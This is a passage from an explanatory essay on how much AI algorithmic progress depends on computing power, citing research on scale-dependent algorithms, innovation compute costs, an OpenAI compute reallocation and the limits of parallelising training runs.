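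The length of that minimum depends partly on whether researchers can test ideas on small models, where some ideas look much less useful than they are on large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives figures for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, the Transformer reduced the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 6 in very small training runs, 28 in runs a hundred times larger, and an estimated 91 at the scale its inventors used when they introduced it in 2017.

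Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that they make one less likely, but expects the effect to be small. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. If so, little of the measured gain comes from their models getting larger between measurements. Davidson's numbers are made up for illustration, and the companies have not published the data needed to check the argument.

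Many useful ideas took little computing power to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The computing power used to develop the more compute-intensive ones doubled every year, but Barnett concluded that a cap on computing power would probably not slow innovation dramatically by itself. However, the catalogue leaves out experiments on ideas that failed, which also use computing power.

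Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives more recent evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers need many experiments to find the algorithms that reduce the computing power needed for the final training run.

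An interruption at OpenAI suggests that such experiments are usually delayed by a shortage of computing power. In August, new security rules cut the computing power used for one kind of training on OpenAI's Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. OpenAI evidently had plenty of other experiments ready, so more computers would have let it run more at once, although the experiments it switched to may have been less valuable than the work they replaced.

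More computers can also shorten a single training run, up to a point. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ useful operations a second would finish 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, and one ten times as large might ideally finish in a little over a day. But training is a long series of small corrections to the model, and each correction starts from the model the previous one produced, so extra chips can't make them all at once, though they can make each one faster or base it on more data.
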